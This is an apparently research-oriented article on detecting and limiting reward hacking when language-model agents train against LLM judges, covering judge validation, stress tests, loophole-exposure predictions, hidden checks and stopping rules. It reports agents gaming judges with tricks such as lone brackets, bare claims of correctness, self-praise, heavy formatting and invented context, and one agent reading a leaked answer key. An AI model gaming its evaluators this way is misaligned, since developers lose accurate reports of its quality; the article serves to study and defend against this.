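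In an early prototype, an automatic optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings were. The optimiser therefore chose this prompt, although GRPO would learn nothing from a judge that gives every output the same score. A developer can guard against such failures by setting aside labelled outputs that play no part in the tuning and checking that the judge scores the good and bad ones differently.

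### Errors in the ranking

For a judge that gives graded scores, a more direct check is to measure how often it scores the worse of two outputs higher, because GRPO learns from score differences within a group of outputs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) calls this rate the selection error and counts a tie as half an error. It also records whether the scores are too high or too low on average.

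To test whether these two measurements predict anything, the researchers chose a task with an exact true reward. The agent has to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request by citing the features that decided it, and a program can work out from the rules which features those were. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on several faulty scorers, most of them also programs, and measured the true reward of every output.

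One scorer checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Extra features can't make an explanation insufficient, so this scorer could not detect padding. Its selection error was 0.21, and its scores were too high. The agent learned to cite more features, and in one run the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the scorer gave a score of 0.940.

Another scorer checked only whether the agent had said "allow" or "block" correctly. Its selection error was 0.50, no better than chance. Nearly every output soon got the maximum score, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave the agent nothing to learn from. A scorer with one access rule missing gave scores that were far too low but mostly in the right order, and agents trained on it ended up about as good as those trained on the true reward.

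For the same amount of misranking, scorers that erred high did about 2.3 times as much damage as scorers that erred low. Erring high was also more harmful in a second implementation, but the size of the damage did not replicate. The padding scorer lowered the agent's true reward by about 0.22 in the original set-up and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten later runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't find out why. They also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false negatives did more harm than random false positives. The case against false positives is therefore strongest when the agent can produce them on purpose.

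One scorer, which used the language model Claude Haiku, had a selection error of 0.09 and gave slightly low scores. The agent trained on its scores finished at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for agents trained on the true reward. This is encouraging, but it was one run, and Haiku only had to identify which features an explanation cited, which is much easier than deciding whether a reply to a patient is accurate and clear.

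### Changing the form and keeping the content

A developer can turn each labelled output into several test cases by making altered copies of it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, tests its judge on correct solutions that have been deliberately changed. The developers know which changes keep a solution correct and which break it, so they know the right verdict without collecting new labels. They had reason to test the judge, because an earlier version had accepted wrong results during training after an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions.

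Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, use altered copies to find out whether a high score comes from an output's form. For each output, their Evaluator Stress Test works as follows:

1. It makes five copies with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keeps the length within 5%.
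2. It makes five copies with the same format but different wording, by paraphrasing the output or extracting its key points.
3. Software checks that the meaning has survived. In a sample that people reviewed, they considered 87% of the copies equivalent to the original.
4. The judge scores all the copies.

Let *F* be the original score minus the average score of the reformatted copies, and *C* the original score minus the average score of the reworded ones. The test computes:

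**G = *F* ÷ (*F* + *C*)**

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A *G* above about 0.6 suggests that the score comes from the format. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9. *F* was 0.08 and *C* was 0.15, so *G* was about 0.35. A repetitive summary full of bullet points got 8.2 from the judge but 5.1 from people. Its *F* was 0.31 and its *C* was −0.12, because rewording had raised its score. The formula gives this summary a *G* of about 1.6, outside the intended range of 0 to 1, so it is safer to look at *F* and *C* separately.

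Akter and colleagues tested the method on language models trained against GPT-4 or Llama judges, with three people labelling 1,200 pairs of responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, 74.2% of the cases the method flagged were real exploitation (precision), and it found 78.6% of all such cases (recall). Overall, they found that about 17% of outputs exploited the judge. At that rate, the method would catch roughly 160 cases in 1,200 outputs, miss 45 and raise 55 false alarms.

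These figures seem to be for the stress test combined with two other detectors, one of which tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with people's. Removing the stress test lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.734 to 0.694. On its own, the stress test caught 76% of exploits that depended on format, but only 11% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations. The judge may give a false claim about ibuprofen the same score in a paragraph as in a bullet point, so changing the format would not expose the error.

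The tests also used outputs from models already in training. Testing a judge on altered copies before training can show that it overrates bullet points, but not whether the agent will learn to exploit this.

### Best-of-n selection as a rehearsal

Best-of-n selection gives a first idea of the effects of optimising against the judge if the developer compares the judge's verdicts on the chosen outputs with a hidden check.

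In Zhou's best-of-16 test, a small Qwen model judged its own programs for 120 programming problems. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of programs that passed hidden tests was 20 percentage points with one program per problem, and 58.8 points when the judge chose among 16. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%, so the judge's acceptance rate must have risen from about 47% to 88%.

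A gap can grow this much even if the judge makes only occasional mistakes. Suppose a problem is too hard for the agent to solve, and the judge accepts one wrong program in five. If the agent makes 16 independent attempts, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%.

Developers can also use the same programs to compare prompts. When Zhou had a Llama judge choose among all 16, the gap was −0.11 with strict instructions (the judge accepted too few programs) and +0.72 with lenient ones. Developers therefore need to test the judge with the exact prompt they plan to use in training.

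A good result in this test is less informative than a bad one, because choosing among 16 outputs is a mild form of optimisation. It corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.8 by the usual formula, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. In Wang's experiments, agents had reached a divergence of 5 to 7 with one judge, and about 14 to 16 with a stronger one, by the time the depth of hacking reached 0.3. Best-of-*n* selection would need about 400 samples per task to reach a divergence of 5, and about two million to reach 13.5. The comparison is rough, since some of the divergence in training is unrelated to fooling the judge, but no practical test before training applies nearly as much optimisation as a full run.

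### Predicting which loophole the agent will find

Even a long list of outputs that fool the judge doesn't tell a developer which of them matter. An agent can't learn a trick from rewards it never receives, so a loophole is dangerous only if the agent sometimes stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewards that the starting agent can expect to earn with it in one training step:

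**exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts**

The judge in the experiments compared the agent's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. The experiments covered 14 known ways to fool such a judge without solving the problem, including a lone curly bracket, the words "Thought process:", and a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each one, they measured the judge's false-positive rate on 471 problems and how often the agent produced it in 4,000 sampled outputs.

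The agent, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never used these patterns on its own. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 outputs, so even a judge that accepted every one would have given them fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. To make the patterns more frequent, the researchers fine-tuned the agent on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. They made three starting agents this way. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated among the patterns so that each pattern had a different share in each agent. With a given judge, a pattern's false-positive rate was the same for all three agents, and only its frequency differed.

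The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Three of them were control runs without added patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test outputs that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in each of them the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure.

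Six later runs were a harder test. The researchers added only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure gave a different prediction from either the false-positive rate or the frequency. They recorded each prediction before training.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct in 12 main runs | Correct in 6 later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
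| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Frequency alone | 2 | 4 |

One of the later runs shows how the pattern that the judge accepts most can lose. The agent wrote 256 outputs per step. In about 0.59% of them, it claimed that its answer was correct and that some theorem would prove it, and the judge accepted this 90% of the time. In 2.13%, it claimed to have analysed the problem with "advanced algorithms", which the judge accepted only 61% of the time. The exposures were:

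- theorem claim: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 rewards per step
- algorithm claim: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewards per step

The agent exploited the algorithm claim first, at step 60, within the predicted window of 44 to 153 steps. A developer who looked only at the judge would have worried about the theorem claim instead. Across the main runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation.

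Overall accuracy was a particularly bad guide to whether the agent would exploit a judge. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another. On the agent's ordinary answers, it had the higher balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers), at 0.979 against 0.933. But it accepted a lone curly bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the agent exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

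Two other experiments support the idea behind exposure. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), acceptance rose while correctness fell when hacks made up half of the starting outputs, but both rose throughout the recorded training when hacks made up a tenth. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held the false-positive rate fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer. Hacking increased as more prompts shared an answer, because what the agent learned on one prompt also earned reward on the others. This is a good reason to measure how often a pattern occurs across all tasks together.

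#### Why hard tasks are riskier

All 12 main runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original agent had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, the agent exploited no pattern, even at exposures of up to 9.4. Among the runs with the four main judges, 12 pairs differed only in the problem set, and in seven of these the agent exploited a pattern on the hard set but not on the easy set.

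GRPO's arithmetic explains much of this. Let *q* be the share of a group of eight outputs that the judge accepts. With rewards of 1 and 0, the group's average is *q*, so an accepted output is 1 − *q* above it. The version of GRPO in these runs then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). The result is the advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces the output:

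**advantage of an accepted output = √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*))**

If the judge accepts one output in eight, that output has an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.7 for each accepted output if it accepts five in eight. Early in training, the judges that agents exploited accepted about a fifth of outputs on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. A successful trick therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Not dividing by the standard deviation, as the Olmo team chose to do, would reduce this difference only slightly.

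The formula also implies that a pattern can grow only if the judge accepts it more often than the agent's other outputs. In one run, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had dominated before and predicted that the one with the next-highest exposure would replace it. The judge accepted this pattern 30% of the time, only slightly above its 26% acceptance rate for all outputs. The pattern did not spread, and a different one dominated instead.

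The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. If it is the main cause, a developer should run these tests on the hardest tasks planned for training.

#### What exposure leaves out

Exposure ranks only the patterns on the developer's list. All 14 patterns here came from earlier studies and are easy for software to detect. For medical advice or creative writing, a developer would first have to collect bad outputs that the judge accepts, sort them into types, and estimate how common each type is. A larger agent might also find a trick that does not appear in those samples.

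The frequencies were also artificial, because the added patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. All 33 runs with added patterns started from one of three agents. On hard problems, exploitation followed in 12 of the 13 runs where the highest exposure was at least 1.92 and in none of the 8 runs where it was lower. The 1.92 figure isn't a reliable safety limit, because it comes from these same runs and a longer run gives rarer patterns more time to collect rewards.

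The prediction also covers only the first exploit. In four later runs, the pattern that the judge accepted more often lost at first, but in three of them it overtook the winner 10 to 130 steps later. Fixing the most exposed loophole may not gain much time. When the researchers blocked the previous winning pattern in two runs, the agent took only 10 and 20 steps longer to exploit another pattern than it had taken to exploit the first.

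### A blind test of early predictors

A developer choosing between judges also wants to know how badly each would fail. Wang tested how well eight candidate measurements, taken before training, and three simpler baselines predict the depth of hacking on eight judge–agent pairs. The best candidate, how steeply an answer's chance of being right rises with the judge's raw score, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the depth of hacking. Zhou's risk score, the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, reached 0.88, and the judge's discrimination reached 0.76. Two measures based on changes to an answer's format or surface did worse, at 0.67 and 0.43.

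Wang then kept the prediction formulas fixed and trained agents against three new judges. The slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and discrimination ordered all three correctly. The slope's predictions of the depth were off by 0.19 on average, and those from discrimination by about 0.10. The test is too small to show that discrimination is the better predictor, since a random order of three judges is entirely right one time in six. But it does not support the slope, whose 0.95 was the best of eight candidates on just eight pairs and was probably partly due to luck.

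## Measuring the truth during training

Tests before training show which errors a judge makes, but they don't reliably predict which errors will become more common as the agent trains. A developer therefore has to keep measuring the true reward during training with a hidden check, a measure that neither the judge nor the training ever uses. The developer runs this check on new tasks at regular checkpoints and compares the results with the judge's scores.

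### Building a hidden check

An answer key is the easiest hidden check to run, but it needs a program to find the agent's final answer, and that program can fail if training changes how the agent writes. In Wang's experiments, some agents gradually stopped putting their answer after the required marker, "####". Two trained agents scored 1% and 6% under a strict program that required the marker. Under a more lenient program, which took the last number if there was no marker, their accuracy was no lower than the starting 33%.

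The lenient program also made mistakes. Wang read 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and 17 were right. In each case another number followed the answer, as in "240 oysters in 2 hours". Twelve of the 17 came from a single judge–agent pair, so the program overstated how often that judge accepted wrong answers. Lyu and colleagues compared their program with a blind reading of 200 outputs and found five disagreements. In all five, the agent had answered correctly but hadn't put the answer in the required box. A few dozen disputed outputs are worth reading at several points in training, because a program that was accurate at the start may not stay accurate.

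For code, the usual hidden check is a set of withheld tests, which should cover more than the tests the agent trains on. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long programming tasks, the visible tests for a database program check each type of query separately, while the withheld tests combine several types in one query. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. However, a program can also fail a withheld test because of an ordinary bug. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore counts a solution as hacking only if it passes the visible tests by copying values from them or returning fixed answers.

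Open-ended work needs people or other models as graders. Experts are the obvious choice, though they are expensive and can also be fooled. Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead human evaluators. Experts need enough time to check an answer's claims, since a quick reading mostly tests how plausible the answer looks.

A panel of models from several companies can grade far more outputs. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with medical and science experts about as closely as human graders agree with each other on comparable benchmarks. But a large panel offers less protection than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on items with known labels. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The number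 of independent votes that such a panel is worth is roughly:

**effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)**

Here *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and three would be worth about 1.7. A panel is still useful for tracking training if none of its members supplies the reward and people regularly grade a sample of the same outputs.

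### Keeping it hidden

A check can leak to the agent through a shared folder. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that could read files and worked in folders that contained earlier evaluation results. One agent found the expected answer there and cited it in its reasoning. The answer key and all earlier results therefore belong on a system the agent can't reach. In the programming experiments, Zhou also automatically checked every judge prompt to make sure it contained no test results.

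If developers add a good check to the reward, the agent would learn to satisfy the check as well. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* illustrates the problem with a scenario in which 90% of ideas for training an AI system produce a bad one, and 90% of good systems pass a test. If only 10% of bad systems pass, half of all the systems that pass are good. If developers train the systems on the test, the bad ones can learn to pass it too, and the share of good ones among those that pass may fall back towards 10%. Selecting systems with a weak test doesn't help much either. If 1% of systems are good and they are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, about 2% of those that pass are good.

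*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept out of it, and that what a developer can still measure depends on what they leave out of training. A developer with two good checks might reasonably train on one but not both.

Repeated tuning weakens a check more slowly. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a judge's prompt, trains an agent with each, and tests each agent on a different set of 200 tasks. If every agent's true success rate is 50%, each measured rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will on average look 6 or 7 points better than it is. Choosing among checkpoints has the same effect. So Wang didn't treat even the largest gain under a judge as an improvement. It was the best of 20 to 25 measurements and only about one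 standard error in size.

The simplest protection is to divide the hidden tasks into two sets. The developer uses one set to make decisions during training and leaves the other unused until the end.

### The gap and the false-positive rate

The judge–truth gap is the easiest measure to plot. A steady gap may only mean that the judge is lenient. A gap is worrying when it widens because the judge accepts more outputs without more of the outputs being correct. When Zhou continued one experiment for five rounds, the judge's acceptance rate rose to about 90% and stayed there, while accuracy changed by 2.4 percentage points on average, less than the variation between runs.

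The gap can also shrink while the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts every right answer, and the agent's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% while the judge's false-positive rate doubles from 30% to 60%. The gap falls from 15 points (0.5 × 0.3) to 12 (0.2 × 0.6) because there are fewer wrong answers left to accept. The agent may be learning both the task and a way to fool the judge. A developer should also plot the false-positive rate, measured on the agent's latest wrong outputs.

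This measurement becomes harder as the agent improves. If 90% of 200 outputs are right, only 20 are wrong, and the standard error of the false-positive rate can be as high as 11 percentage points. The developer then has to collect more outputs, preferably on hard tasks, until there are enough wrong ones.

Random variation can also produce a bad result, so it makes sense to wait for a second one, as Lyu and colleagues did before they counted a trick as exploited. Suppose each test has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 37%, but the chance of two in a row is about 1%.

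An agent may still be improving when its false-positive rate rises. Wang dated the start of hacking to the point where its depth reached 0.3 in two successive five-step windows. In 33 of 42 runs, that point came before the period when the agent's training answers were most accurate. A developer who stopped training at the first sign of hacking might therefore have stopped too early, although much of the later accuracy had a less impressive explanation.

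Length is easy to track but hard to interpret. In the three Gemma runs where Zhou found hacking, the share of outputs that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%, while in the two clean runs it stayed much lower. But in Zhou's Qwen runs, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter. A sudden change in length in either direction is a reason to read some outputs.

### The exploitation rate

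With a rubric, a single overall score can hide which criteria the judge is getting wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tracked the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. Their exploitation rate weights these criteria as the rubric does:

**exploitation rate = weight of new credits that every panel member rejects ÷ weight of all new credits**

Suppose that, under the rubric for the ibuprofen question, the judge newly credits an answer with the blood-pressure warning (weight 5) and with advice to ask a doctor (weight 3). The panel accepts the warning, but none of its three members finds the advice. The exploitation rate for this answer is 3/8, or 37.5%.

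On 300 test questions in each subject, the science runs showed the same contrast between the judges as the medical ones:

| Subject | Judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 19–28%, no upward trend |

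The true share of wrong credits is probably higher, since a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. The trend in the measured share is more informative than its level, but it can also mislead. Suppose 39 of 100 equally weighted new credits are wrong at one checkpoint and 26 of 40 at a later one. The share rises from 39% to 65% even though the number of wrong credits falls, because the number of right credits falls much more, from 61 to 14. A criterion that the agent meets only occasionally can also count as new repeatedly.

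For both reasons, the exploitation rate is best read alongside the panel's own score for the answers. With the weak judge, the panel's score rose far less than the judge's and then levelled off, which supports interpreting the result as reward hacking. The agents' HealthBench scores also support this interpretation. They fell late in training with the weak judge, but with the strong judge they rose until about step 350 and stayed near their peak.

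### A measure from the agent's own probabilities

The exploitation rate is expensive, because three strong models must grade 300 answers at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge at all, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the agent writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't:

1. Put the rubric in the agent's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test question.
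2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the agent gives to each of these answers with the rubric in view.
3. Calculate the same figure for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all the answers.

If an answer averages −0.9 per token with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the difference is −0.5. The average difference is normally below zero. As it approaches zero, the agent is becoming more likely to write the kind of answer it would write with the rubric, even when it isn't shown the rubric.

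The measure works because the agent can already follow a rubric that it can see. When the rubric was in its instructions, even the untrained agent scored 0.75 from the panel in medicine, higher than any trained agent scored without the rubric. Training mainly has to make the agent answer this way without seeing the rubric. If the agent learns to fool the judge instead, the answers it gives without the rubric stop getting closer to the ones it gives with it.

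In all four main runs, the measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop early. In the medical run with that judge, the panel's score and the new measure both peaked at step 250 of 475, so nearly half of the training brought no benefit. Across this run and its repeats with the two larger agents, stopping at the measure's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the judge reward's peak. Judged by the panel's score, stopping late did little damage, though the HealthBench results suggest that the damage was greater.

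Mahmoud and colleagues considered two other explanations for the gap closing. The panel's scores for answers written with the rubric stayed stable during training, which suggests that the gap didn't close because those answers got worse. Answers grew longer under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing, than under the stronger one, which suggests that length didn't close the gap either.

The measure's main limitation is that it assumes a good rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the measure kept improving to the end of training, while judges without the rubric rated the answers as getting worse. It can therefore replace a panel that applies the rubric, but not a check on the rubric itself. It also requires the agent's token probabilities, and the developer must save all the checkpoints because a peak can be recognised only after training past it.

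### Judges with planted biases

With a real judge, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so methods for detecting it are hard to test. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to the reward. In their system, CHERRL, one judge scores each output against a rubric, and another adds 0.5 if the output has a particular unwanted feature. The agent, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trains on the sum. The first judge's score serves as the reference for quality, although that judge is itself a language model. Two of the researchers graded outputs from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from that judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

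The planted features were particular words or phrases, a warm closing, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid format. The researchers tried all four on instruction-following tasks from a dataset called VerInstruct and on medical questions from HealthBench. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where enough outputs earned the bonus and the feature was also common among the highest-scoring outputs. Because any choice of thresholds is partly arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most frequent result.

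Six of the eight runs led to hacking. The table shows when hacking began in each and the estimate from a detection agent (described below). It also shows the odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful output has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means both kinds of output were equally likely to have the feature.

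| Tasks | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Particular phrase | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

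Features that often appeared in good answers were easier for the agent to find. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such features along with the good answers, so they become common before the agent exploits them for the bonus. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, and the agent took over 450 steps to exploit it. Six runs are too few to separate this effect from other causes, and the order of the three earliest onsets doesn't fit this explanation. How often the agent used each feature at the start may also matter, as it did for Lyu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues think two runs showed no hacking because the agent rarely used the feature at the start.

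Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In one HealthBench run, the share of outputs containing a particular phrase grew from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. A developer who measures every 50 steps could find almost no affected outputs at one check and a majority at the next. The rigid format spread much more slowly, probably because it was hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained agent for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95% of the time.

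The runs add to the evidence that a benchmark judged by a language model is a poor hidden check. On a strict instruction-following test, the VerInstruct agent that learned to praise itself scored 23.7, while an agent trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising agent scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5.

#### An agent that reads the training log

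Wang and colleagues then built a detection agent to find the onset from the training log alone. It has access to the requests, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares outputs from early and late in training, proposes a feature that may have changed, counts how often it appears at different steps, and narrows down when the count begins to climb.

The best version found hacking in all six runs and cost about five cents per run. Its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the format run, where the change was so gradual that the reference onset could lie anywhere from step 301 to step 443. A general coding agent with the same underlying model was off by 33 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read three outputs at each of 16 steps without comparing the steps, missed the hacking in three of the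 six runs. A friendly closing, for example, looks harmless in a single answer, and the problem is visible only when nearly every answer has one.

These results are promising for developers without a hidden check, but they don't include a false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues report no results for the detection agent on the two runs without hacking or on a run with an unbiased judge. The agent also had the complete log, including late outputs where the trick was obvious, which would not yet exist for a live monitor. Its explanations were less reliable than its dates. For example, it described the warm closing as padding with commentary, so someone would still have to read the outputs to decide what to fix. The planted features were also easy to see in the text, unlike a false medical claim in a fluent paragraph.

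### Rising curves that mislead

Even accuracy measured with an answer key can rise when the agent's most likely answers haven't improved. Software usually picks an agent's words at random according to their probabilities, so training can raise accuracy just by making the agent give its most likely answer more often. Wang calls this sampling sharpening.

An agent might give the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. If training raises the share of its most common answer to 80%, its sampled accuracy doubles. But the answer it gives when the software always picks the most likely next token was right both before and after training.

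Wang found this pattern after 50 training steps with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The larger agent's sampled accuracy on new problems rose by 23 percentage points, from 33.5% to about 57%. Its best-guess accuracy started at 58% and rose by only 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The smaller agent gained 13 points in sampled accuracy and 0.4 points in best-guess accuracy. A user who receives sampled answers does benefit from the training, but could have had about the same accuracy from the untrained agent by turning off random sampling.

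To test whether the judge caused the sampling sharpening, Wang trained both agents in the same way with the answer key as the reward. The sharpening appeared there too, so it came from the training method and was not a sign of hacking. The smaller agent's sampled accuracy rose from 23% to a peak of 47% during training with either the answer key or the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, so these figures could not distinguish the two rewards.

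In the control, the answer key raised the larger agent's best-guess accuracy by the end of the 150 steps, so that agent's failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller agent showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so the method or the short run may have been the problem, and a better judge might not have helped. A developer with an answer key for some tasks can run the same control before paying for a new judge. The control shouldn't be too short, because at step 50 even the larger agent showed no clear gain from the answer key.

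#### New tasks with the old judge

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports a more dramatic curve, which appeared by accident. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference. Su also tracked accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training. Accuracy stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more.

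The questions were new, but GPT-4o was still the judge, so Su searched the answers for the reference answer or its main words. In a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference. Of those marked correct, 85% did not contain it. Su doesn't explain why the judged accuracy in this sample is so much lower than the 95% on the training curve. Before training, 8% of the agent's answers had contained the reference, so the agent showed no sign of having learned any facts.

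The new answers were longer and full of headings, bullet points and bold text, and on HotpotQA more than half included an invented "Key context" section. Asking GPT-4o again didn't help, because its errors were consistent rather than random. Over five repeats on the same SimpleQA answers, the share it marked correct stayed between 32% and 34%.

To test whether the format was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to the untrained agent's answers without changing their content. The share marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, or to 20% when another model did the reformatting. Su concludes that the trained agent's high scores come entirely from its formatting. The test supports a large effect of formatting, but 17% to 20% is well below 31%, so the invented context may have contributed. The reformatting model might also have added some correct facts, and Su doesn't report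 searching again for the reference answers.

This happened in only one of 16 combinations of agent and training data. Su later switched to a much shorter judge prompt and saw no further hacking in many more runs. That is encouraging, but the new prompt is also used for both training and evaluation, so the search for reference answers is still worth repeating.

### When to stop

A rule for stopping works best if the developer writes it down before training, when there is no rising curve to defend. The following version combines the measures above, though its exact numbers are rough choices:

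1. Measure the untrained agent's hidden score and the judge's false-positive rate on its outputs.
2. Repeat both measurements every 25 steps or so, and save a checkpoint each time. Measure best-guess and sampled accuracy separately if the task has exact answers.
3. If the false-positive rate is at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two checks in a row, pause and read the wrong outputs that the judge accepted. Stop if they share a trick that is spreading.
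4. Stop if the judge reward has kept rising but the hidden score hasn't beaten its previous best for three checks in a row.
5. Return to the checkpoint with the best hidden score, and test it once on the tasks that have stayed unopened.

Small hidden sets make step 4 unreliable, because a real gain of two points can't be distinguished from noise when the standard error is 3.5. The final assessment considers how many human labels such comparisons need.

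When no hidden check covers the whole task, part of it may still have known answers. The health website's developer can't look up whether a reply is clear, but a pharmacist can list the facts a reply about ibuprofen must get right. The developer can then measure how often the judge accepts replies with a false claim, and have human readers assess clarity.

When the agent gives a final answer that a judge could work out for itself, a second judge can solve the problem first and then compare the two answers. Zhou tried this on wrong answers from two of the hacked Gemma runs. When a Qwen judge scored them in the ordinary way, it accepted 62% from one run and 64% from the other. When it had to solve the problem first, it accepted at most 1%.

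For open-ended tasks, the self-internalization gap can help if people have checked the rubric, and an agent that reads the logs can suggest what has changed. People should also compare early and late outputs for the same requests without knowing which are which. If even that is impossible, a short run is safer, and the developer shouldn't count a higher judge reward as evidence that the agent has improved.

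## Changing the training so that exploitation pays less

Stopping at the best checkpoint limits the damage from a flawed judge, but it also ends the learning. A developer who wants the agent to keep improving can instead change the training so that the agent has a harder time learning to exploit the judge or gets less reward for doing so.

### Limiting how far the agent moves

The KL penalty is the usual way to limit how far training moves the agent from its starting point. The training software takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an output has become since training began, multiplies it by a coefficient β, and subtracts the result from the output's reward. Suppose β is 0.05, and the judge gives 0.9 to a summary that has become 55 times more likely and 0.8 to one that is no more likely than before. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, so the first summary's reward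 drops by 0.2 to 0.7, below the second's 0.8.

This penalty reduces the reward for a sound new way of solving a problem as much as it does for a trick. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a coded rule checked the answers, a Qwen agent with half a billion parameters scored 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it. A larger agent lost only half a percentage point. Some developers, including the Olmo team, now leave the penalty out when a rule supplies the reward, but the case for keeping it is stronger when the reward comes from a judge.

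Early stopping needs no extra computing, but it can't raise the agent's peak performance. Ackermann and colleagues also trained agents on general requests with a learned reward model, and stopped every run early according to its win rate on the training prompts. An agent with 3 billion parameters beat the reference answers in 44.2% of comparisons with early stopping alone. Adding a KL penalty raised this to 52.8%, so the two safeguards don't replace each other.

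### Avoiding narrow peaks in the reward

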